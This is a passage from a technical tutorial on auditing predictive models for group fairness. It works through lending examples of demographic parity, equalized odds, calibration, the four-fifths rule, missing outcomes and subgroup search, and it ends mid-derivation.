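# Auditing trained models for group fairness violations across subpopulations

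## What a group-fairness audit examines

A group-fairness audit tests a trained predictive model, such as one that a bank uses to decide on loans, an employer to shortlist candidates or a hospital to pick patients for extra care. The auditor compares the model's outputs across groups of people, such as women and men, or applicants under and over 50, and asks whether the groups fare differently, by how much and why. A single accuracy figure can hide poor results for one group. In an example from *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a test set holds 90 people from one group and 10 from another, and a model that is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10 still has an overall accuracy of 90 percent.

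Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination, with agreed roles and duties, that covers procedures and paperwork as well as results. They prefer "disaggregated evaluation", which means reporting performance separately for each group. Much of the technical literature still uses "audit" for this narrower test of outputs.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

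Most models that auditors examine produce a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome. A decision-maker then compares the score with a threshold. If a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.72 chance of repaying, the lender approves the loan at a threshold of 0.65 but refuses it at 0.75. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that in the simplest case, where the score is the true probability and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a threshold of one half produces the fewest mistakes. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set a higher threshold.

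An auditor therefore needs to examine both scores and decisions, because a decision rule can treat groups unequally even when the scores it uses are sound. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that fairness depends on how a policy that relies on a model affects people, and is not an inherent property of the model.

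An audit uses records that the model was not trained on, called audit data. A model can fit chance patterns in its training records, and so perform better on them than it will on new applicants. Each audit record holds the model's output, the person's group membership and, where known, the true outcome. Group membership here usually means a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. An auditor can work with these data alone. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an auditor who receives only the protected attributes, the true outcome and the decision, and who may not know what other inputs the model uses, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought.

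The model may have been trained without the protected attributes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), for instance, removes them from the model's inputs in its experiments and uses them only to sort people into groups. An audit is still needed in such cases because, as *Classification* explains, many features that each correlate weakly with sex or race can together predict it well, so a model without the attribute can behave much like a model with it.

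When the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, every record falls into one of four cases. In lending, let a "positive" be an applicant who would repay. Approving that applicant is a true positive, and refusing them is a false negative. Approving an applicant who would default is a false positive, and refusing them is a true negative. A false negative denies the applicant a loan they would have repaid, while a false positive costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay. A "positive" need not be a good outcome. In a model that predicts crime, it is a person who reoffends, so a false positive harms the person wrongly predicted to reoffend.

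In this worked example, an invented lender has 2,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. In A, 600 would repay, and the lender approves 480 of them; the other 400 would default, and it approves 80 of those. In B, 400 would repay, and the lender approves 320 of them; the other 600 would default, and it approves 120 of those.

| Group | Would repay, approved (true positives) | Would repay, refused (false negatives) | Would default, approved (false positives) | Would default, refused (true negatives) | All applicants |
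|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 | 1,000 |
| B | 320 | 80 | 120 | 480 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome, here 60 percent in A and 40 percent in B. A real lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in a real audit two of the table's four columns would be partly guesswork.

### Groups and individuals

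Group fairness concerns rates. It compares, say, the share of approvals in A with the share in B, whoever the approved people happen to be. Individual fairness concerns pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that any two people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Their formal version needs a distance d(x, y) between persons x and y, which is close to 0 for people who are alike for the purposes of the task and close to 1 for people who are very unlike. The model M may be partly random, so it assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the condition is

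D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the simplest choice of D is the gap between two approval probabilities. If two applicants stand at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70 percent chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 percent.

This condition is meant to prevent obvious injustices that equal rates alone permit. A lender could equalise approvals between A and B by approving members of B at random, rejecting some creditworthy people in B while approving others who are less creditworthy. But the condition requires a distance that specifies how similar any two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues count defining it among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this difficulty has held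 individual fairness back in practice. Group statistics require much less. As Kearns and colleagues point out, an auditor can check them without assumptions about the underlying population, which largely explains why most audits examine groups.

Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees equal approval rates in two groups if and only if the groups are close together under the chosen distance. A distance based on ability to repay would separate the lender's groups, because fewer people in B would repay, so treating similar applicants similarly could leave approval rates unequal. Binns argues that such conflicts between individual and group fairness come from unstated assumptions about the particular case, not from the principles themselves. In the lender's case, the unstated assumption might concern why fewer people in B would repay, and whether past injustice contributed.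 Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that the condition of Dwork and colleagues is closely related to a group criterion, under which average scores should differ between groups only as much as base rates do.

### Which groups to compare

Before computing anything, the auditor has to decide which groups to compare. The usual starting point is the list of groups protected by law. US credit law, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the 1974 statute covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added the other grounds in 1976.

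Laws also differ on which inequalities matter. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others without a legitimate justification, and a gap in approval rates is natural evidence for such a claim. The US Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing cases but has never ruled on whether the credit statute allows them. The CFPB now holds that it does not. The agency's rule had an effective date of 21 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations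 have since sued over the change. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, and Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's complaint that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices. The same gap between A and B may therefore expose a lender to liability under one law but not another.

A list of legally protected groups is also a poor guide to who is at risk. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 fairness studies of AI in healthcare. Ninety percent defined groups by demographic variables, most often sex (67 percent) and race or ethnicity (64 percent), and less often age (36 percent). The researchers then asked patients, clinicians and developers who might be harmed by three prediction tools under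 consideration at Stanford Health Care. They identified eleven groups from the answers, most of them distinguished by medical or economic circumstances. All three tools come from one institution, so the exact number means little, but the researchers found groups that a standard list would have missed. Standard lists also fit some countries poorly. Mahamadou and colleagues mention caste in South Asia and the urban-rural divide in Africa, neither of which appears in US frameworks.

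Choosing whom to compare is a moral question as well as a legal one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) confines group fairness to socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, because theories of discrimination deal with these. It adds that membership should plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. On this account, an auditor has no reason to compare applicants by the last digit of their phone number, even if doing so would reveal a gap. The auditor must also judge who within each group has an equal claim to the favourable decision, which the figures in the table cannot settle. If every applicant has the same claim to a loan, the auditor should compare everyone in A with everyone in B. If only people who would repay have a claim, the auditor should compare the 600 such people in A with the 400 in B.

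After choosing race, sex and age, the auditor has to divide them into categories. One dataset in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* groups everyone over 45 together, while another has an age band from 30 to 50, so a 48-year-old is grouped with 70-year-olds in the first and with 31-year-olds in the second. Race is even harder to categorize. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a survey of 60 fairness papers that found 14 different racial classifications, none of which matched the US Census, and they warn that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

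Some auditors group people by features they can observe directly. The Gender Shades study, a well-known test of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs, sorted faces by skin tone. Barocas and colleagues explain that this approach avoids some of the problems with recording race and gender. These are social categories, so an evaluator must ask people, trust official documents or infer from appearance, and each method can go wrong or give offence. They also point out that findings about hair length, for example, do not establish much about gender, and that groups based on race and gender include some of the most disadvantaged people. Some people may not want anyone to record their group membership, whatever the audit might uncover.

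Combining attributes quickly multiplies the number of groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. The paper finds no clear point at which to stop dividing. In practice, the amount of data often sets the limit. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) keeps a group only if the test data contain at least 25 labelled members of it, whereas *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* keeps any group of two or more. A cutoff of 25 gives steadier figures but drops the smallest minorities from the audit.

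An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues observe that a critic could accuse any imperfect model of unfairness to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The solution is to define groups by attributes that don't depend on the model's mistakes, and to limit in advance how those attributes can be combined.

### The order of the work

An auditor takes the model as fixed, whereas a developer training a fairer model changes it until it meets some constraint, often with a loss of accuracy. In the training method of Kearns and colleagues, which combines auditing and training, a learner proposes a model, an auditor finds a subgroup that the model treats badly, and the learner adjusts the model. Many auditors cannot get the model changed in this way, and outsiders in particular can usually only supply inputs and observe outputs.

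The auditor usually begins with counts like the lender's and computes how often each group gets a loan and how often the lender errs about its members. The auditor then searches within the broad groups, since a model can treat A and B alike on average and still treat, say, women over 50 in B much worse. Some of the gaps this search finds will be due to chance, so the auditor has to confirm them, preferably on fresh records. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, in which the evaluator is free to look anywhere, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, and they class most of the famous examples as exploratory. Once a gap is confirmed, the auditor tries to find out whether it comes from the applicants' circumstances, the records, the model or the threshold. Finally, the auditor has to choose between fairness criteria, because two reasonable definitions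 of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same table, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

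## How each fairness criterion is measured

The lender's table supports conflicting judgments about fairness. Applicants in B get loans less often than applicants in A, which looks unfair to B. But the lender refuses creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups, and B's loans default more often than A's, which the lender could present as leniency toward B. Each of these three comparisons corresponds to a different fairness criterion with its own calculation.

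In the formulas, G stands for a person's group, Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not), R for the model's score, and Ŷ, read "Y-hat", for the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). The condition after the bar limits which people are counted, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A's members who are approved.

### Three families of criteria

Most group fairness criteria belong to one of three families. Independence criteria compare whole groups, separation criteria compare people with the same true outcome, and sufficiency criteria compare people who received the same score or decision.

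Demographic parity is the main independence criterion. It requires equal selection rates, a selection rate being the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share some further trait W, such as an income bracket:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = B) for every value w

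The result depends heavily on W, the attributes the auditor holds fixed when comparing groups. A lender that wanted to avoid group B could refuse everyone from the postcodes where most of B live. An auditor who compared only applicants from the same postcode would find equal approval rates and miss the discrimination. Postcode would be a proxy here, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute.

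Equal opportunity belongs to the separation family. It requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, which makes the false positive rates equal too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0

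These criteria focus on who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Many credit models predict default rather than repayment, so borrowers who repay count as negatives, and testing equal opportunity means comparing false positive rates across groups.

Predictive parity is a sufficiency criterion. It requires that approved applicants repay equally often in each group, or in other words that approvals have the same precision:

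P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Full sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision also requires that refused applicants would have repaid equally often. Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. Among people with a score of 0.7, about 70 percent should repay in every group, and likewise for every other score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and group g

Calibration is slightly stricter than sufficiency. If 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in both group A and group B, sufficiency holds at that score because the score has the same meaning in both groups. Calibration fails because the score overstates the repayment rate.

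### The criteria applied to the lender

The counts from the lender's table settle four of the six criteria.

| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 440 / 1,000 = 44% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 480 / 600 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% | Passes |
| Equalized odds (false positive rate as well) | 80 / 400 = 20% | 120 / 600 = 20% | Passes |
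| Predictive parity (precision) | 480 / 560 = 85.7% | 320 / 440 = 72.7% | Fails |

Of the 440 people refused in A, 27.3 percent would have repaid, compared with 14.3 percent of the 560 refused in B. The lender's decisions therefore violate sufficiency for both approved and refused applicants, although they satisfy equalized odds exactly. The two criteria generally conflict when base rates differ, as they do here.

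Conditional demographic parity depends on information that the table lacks. Suppose 650 applicants in A and 350 in B have high incomes, and the lender approves 70 percent of high-income and 30 percent of low-income applicants in both groups. That gives 455 + 105 = 560 approvals in A and 245 + 195 = 440 in B, as in the table. The lender would satisfy conditional demographic parity on income while approving applicants in B 12 percentage points less often. Whether this excuses the gap depends on whether income is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan.

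A well-built model can fail a separation criterion. Pfohl and colleagues found that even models that make the best possible predictions from their inputs generally have unequal error rates when populations differ. If more of one group's applicants are borderline cases, any model will make more mistakes about that group. The best possible model satisfies sufficiency if its inputs include group membership. But satisfying sufficiency is weak evidence of quality, because a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can do so too.

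### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test of selection rates comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and checks whether the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8.

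The lender's impact ratio for B is 44 / 56 = 0.786, so it would fail. The rule covers hiring and promotion, not loans, but the arithmetic is the same. Eight more approvals in B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, which would pass. A result this close to the threshold needs a significance test before anyone relies on it.

The four-fifths rule's official standing weakened sharply in 2026. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026)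 reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review quoted the EEOC as saying that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains, so employers still have a reason to compute impact ratios, but they have less official guidance on what ratio is low enough to matter.

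### Differences and ratios

A criterion is either met or not, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out, whereas a metric measures how far a model is from meeting it. The usual metrics are the difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders. The lender has a difference of 12 points and a ratio of 0.786. A stricter lender that approves 10 percent of A and 6 percent of B is fairer by the difference, which is 4 points, but less fair by the ratio, which is 0.6.

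Ratios also depend on the overall level of approval. If the original lender's approval rates were 12 points higher for each group, at 68 and 56 percent, the difference would still be 12 points, but the ratio would rise to 0.82 and pass the four-fifths rule. A ratio also changes when the auditor counts refusals instead of approvals. With approval rates of 96 percent for A and 84 percent for B, the impact ratio is 0.875, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the refusal rates are 4 and 16 percent, so members of B are four times as likely to be refused. The difference is 12 points either way.

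A difference in rates is the number of extra people per hundred who miss out, so it suits questions about the scale of harm. A ratio is more informative when the decision is rare, since a gap of 4 points matters a great deal if only one applicant in ten succeeds. Converting one into the other requires the underlying rates. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) recommend reporting each group's own value with a confidence interval and leaving domain experts to judge which differences are a problem. This is sound advice even for an auditor who must apply a ratio test, because readers can calculate the ratio from the reported rates, but not the reverse.

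### Thresholds and scores

All the results so far use one decision threshold. Suppose the lender's model gives only two scores in each group. In A, 560 applicants score 0.857 and 440 score 0.273. In B, 440 score 0.727 and 560 score 0.143. Each score is the share of applicants with that score who would repay, rounded to three places, so the scores are calibrated within both groups. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the lender's table, but other thresholds give very different results.

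| Threshold | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% and 44% | 100% and 80% | 100% and 20% |
| 0.5 | 56% and 44% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| 0.8 | 56% and 0% | 80% and 0% | 20% and 0% |

The model satisfies equalized odds at a threshold of 0.5 and violates it badly at 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.1 it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity, but only because everyone gets a loan. A real model produces many different scores, so its rates change more gradually, but the auditor still has to test the threshold in use and any that the lender might move to. In this example, the decisions also fail predictive parity even though the scores behind them are calibrated. With a single threshold for everyone, precision was 85.7 percent in A and 72.7 percent in B,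 so a gap in precision does not prove that a lender set a lower threshold for one group.

Petersen and colleagues give several reasons for auditing scores directly. The threshold may be unknown or may vary over time. Any test of decisions makes assumptions about how serious different mistakes are relative to each other. Sometimes a doctor or judge reads the score without a formal decision rule that could be tested. Petersen and colleagues therefore examine calibration and discriminative ability, both of which should be similar across groups. Discriminative ability is how well the scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not.

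To check calibration, an auditor sorts each group's members into bins by score and plots the share who repaid in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If B's curve lies above it, members of B repay more often than their scores predict. However, calibration alone is easy to satisfy. A model that gave every member of A a score of 0.6 and every member of B a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, since those are the groups' repayment rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve everyone in A and nobody in B.

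Auditors therefore also measure discriminative ability, usually with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who would repay scores higher than a randomly chosen person who would default, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The base-rate model has an AUC of 0.5 in each group, while the two-score model has an AUC of 0.8 in both.

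Equal AUCs don't rule out differences in how a model ranks people across groups, because each AUC compares only members of the same group. These differences matter when applicants from both groups compete for the same loans. Petersen and colleagues mention a variant called xAUC that compares people across groups. The two-score model has calibrated scores and equal AUCs, yet a member of A who would repay outranks a member of B who would default 96 percent of the time, while a member of B who would repay outranks a member of A who would default only 64 percent of the time.

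Petersen and colleagues also track how each group's representation among the people selected changes with the threshold. They divide a group's share of the people selected by its share of those who truly have the outcome. B makes up 40 percent of the lender's creditworthy applicants and, at a threshold of 0.5, 44 percent of the approved ones. The ratio is 1.1, so B is slightly over-represented by this measure. At a threshold of 0.8, the ratio drops to zero. The measure matters most when a fixed number of places go to the highest scores, as in medical triage, because the cutoff may be unknown in advance.

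The same researchers tested these methods on a model that predicts depression from demographic data in a national registry. AUCs ranged from about 0.6 to 0.75 across groups. Groups with higher AUCs tended to receive more extreme scores, so their members were selected sooner. So when a scarce service goes to the people with the highest scores, a group whose outcomes are harder to predict can receive less of it, even if its average risk is just as high.

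The expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, tends to make small groups look worse calibrated than large ones. An auditor who uses it to compare a large majority with a small minority may therefore report a calibration gap that does not exist. The measure sorts predictions into bins and averages the size of the gap between predicted and observed rates across them. In a small group, chance alone creates gaps, and they cannot cancel out because the measure ignores their direction. Petersen and colleagues reduce the problem with a corrected measure that chooses the number of bins to suit the data and keeps at least ten people in each. In their simulations, it came closer to the true error than the standard measures did.

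### Outcomes the lender never sees

Measuring demographic parity requires only decisions and group membership, and its conditional version also requires the further trait W, such as income. These two criteria are the easiest to check because all the others require true outcomes, and a real lender has outcomes only for the loans it makes. It would know that 480 of its 560 borrowers in group A and 320 of its 440 borrowers in group B repaid. Those counts are enough to check predictive parity, but calculating the true positive rate also requires the number of refused applicants who would have repaid.

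If the auditor leaves out the refused applicants, every remaining record is an approval, so the true and false positive rates are both 100 percent in each group and equalized odds appears to hold for any lender. The auditor can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible true positive rates. In group A, the rate is 100 percent if none of the 440 refused applicants would have repaid, and 480 / 920, or 52 percent, if all of them would have. In group B, it could be anywhere from 36 to 100 percent. These ranges are wide enough to allow a large gap in either direction.

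Most auditors will want to narrow the ranges with an assumption, but a wrong assumption can produce a false disparity. If the auditor assumes that a quarter of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the estimated true positive rates are 480 / 590 = 81.4 percent in A and 320 / 460 = 69.6 percent in B. The auditor would then report a gap of nearly 12 points for a lender whose true rates are identical, because the assumed share is a little too low for A and much too high for B.

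The problem also affects an auditor who tests a new model on records of past loans, because those records cover only people whom an earlier process approved. Pfohl and colleagues analyzed how this kind of selection affects a model that predicts optimally for each group in the selected records. If selection depends only on the model's inputs or on group membership, the model remains calibrated for the full population. If it depends only on the true outcome, the groups' calibration curves match but no longer follow the diagonal. If it depends on the outcome together with inputs or group membership, both calibration and sufficiency can fail.

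For the lender, the harmless case would arise if past decisions used only information that the new model also has. Even then, the auditor would need some past borrowers with low scores to check the model's predictions for such applicants. The harmful case could arise if loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions of applicants, those impressions predicted repayment, and officers used them differently for A and B. An auditor cannot tell which case applies from the approved records alone. The auditor has to find out how the lender made earlier decisions, or persuade it to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and observe whether they repay.

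Criminal justice has a similar problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that past judges may have released far fewer members of some groups, which leaves fewer outcomes to learn from, and that police may detect reoffending more often in some groups than in others. In the second case, the auditor has an outcome for everyone released, but it partly reflects police attention, so error rates computed from it can look equal across groups when the true rates differ.

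### More than two groups

One difference or ratio describes the gap between two groups, but ten subgroups form 45 pairs, and a developer choosing between models or a regulator setting a limit often wants a single number. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to produce one. The auditor first decides whether to compare every pair of subgroups or each subgroup with the average. The auditor may then weight some gaps more than others, and finally combines them, for example by taking the largest, adding them up or counting how many exceed a tolerance. Most researchers working on overlapping attributes report the largest gap, usually without defending the choice.

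Monnier and colleagues use invented true positive rates for four subgroups to show what the largest gap can conceal. In all their unequal patterns, the lowest rate is 0.1 and the highest is 0.9, so the largest gap is 0.8. The following figures show three patterns of the same kind, for subgroups of equal size.

| True positive rates | Largest gap | Sum of all six gaps | Sum of distances from the average | Gaps above 0.1 | Gaps above 0.6 |
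|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group left behind: 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two blocks: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gradual spread: 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The gradual spread is the worst pattern if the auditor counts gaps above 0.1, but the best if the threshold is 0.6. The pattern with one group left behind is the fairest by the sum of all gaps, but not by the distances from the average. A developer told to improve one of these measures could make a model worse on another.

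Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals when they trained seven standard models on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict income, and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one measure. For one of them, a type of support vector classifier, the largest gap was smaller than any other model's, but it ranked last on every measure that counted gaps above a tolerance. Some of the subgroups contain very few high earners, so chance probably explains some of the changes in ranking.

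Fairness measures tend to disagree more as the number of subgroups grows. Monnier and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of subgroup rates, ranked them by several measures, and computed how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between pairs of measures ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Real subgroup rates are not random draws, so these exact figures will not apply to a particular audit. The trend still matters because adding one two-valued attribute doubles the number of subgroups.

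Weighting subgroups by size reduces the influence of small, noisy samples, but also of small minorities, who may be most at risk. Giving smaller subgroups more weight increases minorities' influence but amplifies the noise. Monnier and colleagues argue that the purpose of the audit should decide such questions. They suggest counting large gaps in false positive rates if the worry is that one group faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, and adding up all the gaps in selection rates if the worry is broad inequality in predicted incomes.

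Whichever summary the auditor picks, calculating it directly from a sample will usually exaggerate the disparity between subgroups. Lum, Zhang and Bower's *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that this happens with the common summaries because random error spreads the subgroups' measured rates apart even when their true rates are equal. Splitting the same records into more, smaller subgroups can therefore widen the largest gap with no change in the model. The auditor needs to correct the summary for this and report every subgroup's rate and size beside it.

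## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The lender refuses 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in each of groups A and B, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose the auditor also splits the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants by sex.

| Creditworthy applicants | Men refused | Women refused | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 300 (30%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
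| Group B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Both groups | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The lender refuses creditworthy women in B seven times as often as creditworthy men in B, but an auditor who compared only A with B and men with women would find a refusal rate of 20 percent in every group. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, but the pattern can arise without anyone intending it.

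Courts have faced the same problem. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against them. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, as opposed to Black people or women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

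*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba et al., 2026) reports 1,229 possible subgroups in a US census dataset with 4 protected attributes. Another dataset, with 12 protected attributes, has about 56 million possible subgroups but only 138,554 people. An auditor can check every combination of two or three attributes, but needs a search method when there are a dozen or more.

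### Measuring a subgroup's violation

A search needs a quantity to maximise. The raw gap in refusal rates is a poor choice, because a "subgroup" of one refused applicant has a refusal rate of 100 percent. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply the gap by the subgroup's size. For equal opportunity, the violation of a subgroup g is

v(g) = P(g = 1, Y = 1) × |P(Ŷ = 0 | g = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1)|

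where g = 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The first factor is the share of all applicants who are both creditworthy and in the subgroup. The second is the gap between the subgroup's refusal rate and the overall rate, counting only creditworthy people. Creditworthy women in B make up 200 of the 2,000 applicants, and their refusal rate is 15 points above the overall 20 percent, so their violation is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Put another way, the lender would have refused 40 of these women at the overall rate but refused 70, and the 30 extra refusals equal 1.5 percent of all applicants. For demographic parity, the auditor counts everyone in the subgroup and compares selection rates instead.

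A model passes at tolerance γ (gamma) if no subgroup in a chosen collection has a violation above γ. A subgroup with a violation above γ is an unfairness certificate, and anyone with the records can verify it by counting.

The formal definition of an auditing algorithm uses γ and a second tolerance, γ′ ≤ γ. If any subgroup's violation exceeds γ, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a subgroup whose violation exceeds γ′. If no violation exceeds γ′, it must return "fair". With γ = 0.012 and γ′ = 0.008, it would have to return a subgroup for the lender, though not necessarily the worst one. A model whose largest violation was 0.010 could get either result.

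The formula ignores the direction of the gap. In the lender's case, all four combinations of group and sex have the same violation, 0.015, because men in A and women in B each have 30 refusals too many, while men in B and women in A each have 30 too few. An algorithm could therefore return men in B, the most favoured subgroup, as its certificate. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign for this reason and treats identifying the favoured and disadvantaged groups as an essential part of an audit.

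The auditor also has to choose the collection of subgroups to search, usually conjunctions or linear thresholds. A conjunction fixes the values of some attributes, as in "women over 50 in B". A linear threshold gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total reaches a cutoff. For example, with two points for being a woman, one for being over 50 and one for being in B, a cutoff of three selects women who are over 50, in B, or both. Linear thresholds include all the conjunctions and can handle numerical attributes directly. However, Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions for identifying a single disadvantaged subgroup, because a linear threshold may combine parts of several.

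Neither collection covers every pattern. Men in A and women in B together have a refusal rate of 32 percent and a violation of 0.03, twice that of any single combination, but no conjunction or linear threshold on group and sex selects exactly those people. A model that passes the audit has therefore passed only for the collection the auditor searched.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

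The main theoretical result of Kearns and colleagues is that finding a certificate is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. A learner receives labelled examples and a collection of prediction rules. If the best rule in the collection is more accurate than random guessing by some margin, the learner must find a rule that is also more accurate than random guessing, though possibly by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the examples perfectly, and "weak" means that the margin may be small.

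The connection comes from treating each subgroup as a rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. The rule for women in B predicts that the lender will refuse creditworthy women in B and approve every other creditworthy applicant. If refusals were unrelated to group and sex, the rule could do no better than chance.

1. Keep only the creditworthy applicants. Equal opportunity then becomes a matter of equal refusal rates within this set. Women in B are 20 percent of the set, so their violation within it is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. This is double the earlier figure because half of all applicants are creditworthy.

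2. Let r be the refusal rate in the set, s the subgroup's share of the set, and d the subgroup's refusal rate minus r. The rule is right about the members whom the lender refuses and the non-members whom it approves. Adding these together gives

 accuracy = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r) + 2sd

The first two terms are the accuracy the rule would have if refusals were unrelated to membership. The last term is twice the subgroup's signed violation.

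3. Suppose that the model refuses exactly half of the set, so r = 1/2. The first two terms then add up to 1/2 whatever the subgroup's size, and the accuracy is 1/2 + 2sd. A subgroup with a violation of 0.03 and too many refusals therefore gives a rule that is right 56 percent of the time. If the subgroup has too few refusals, the rule is right 44 percent of the time, and the opposite rule is right 56 percent of the time.

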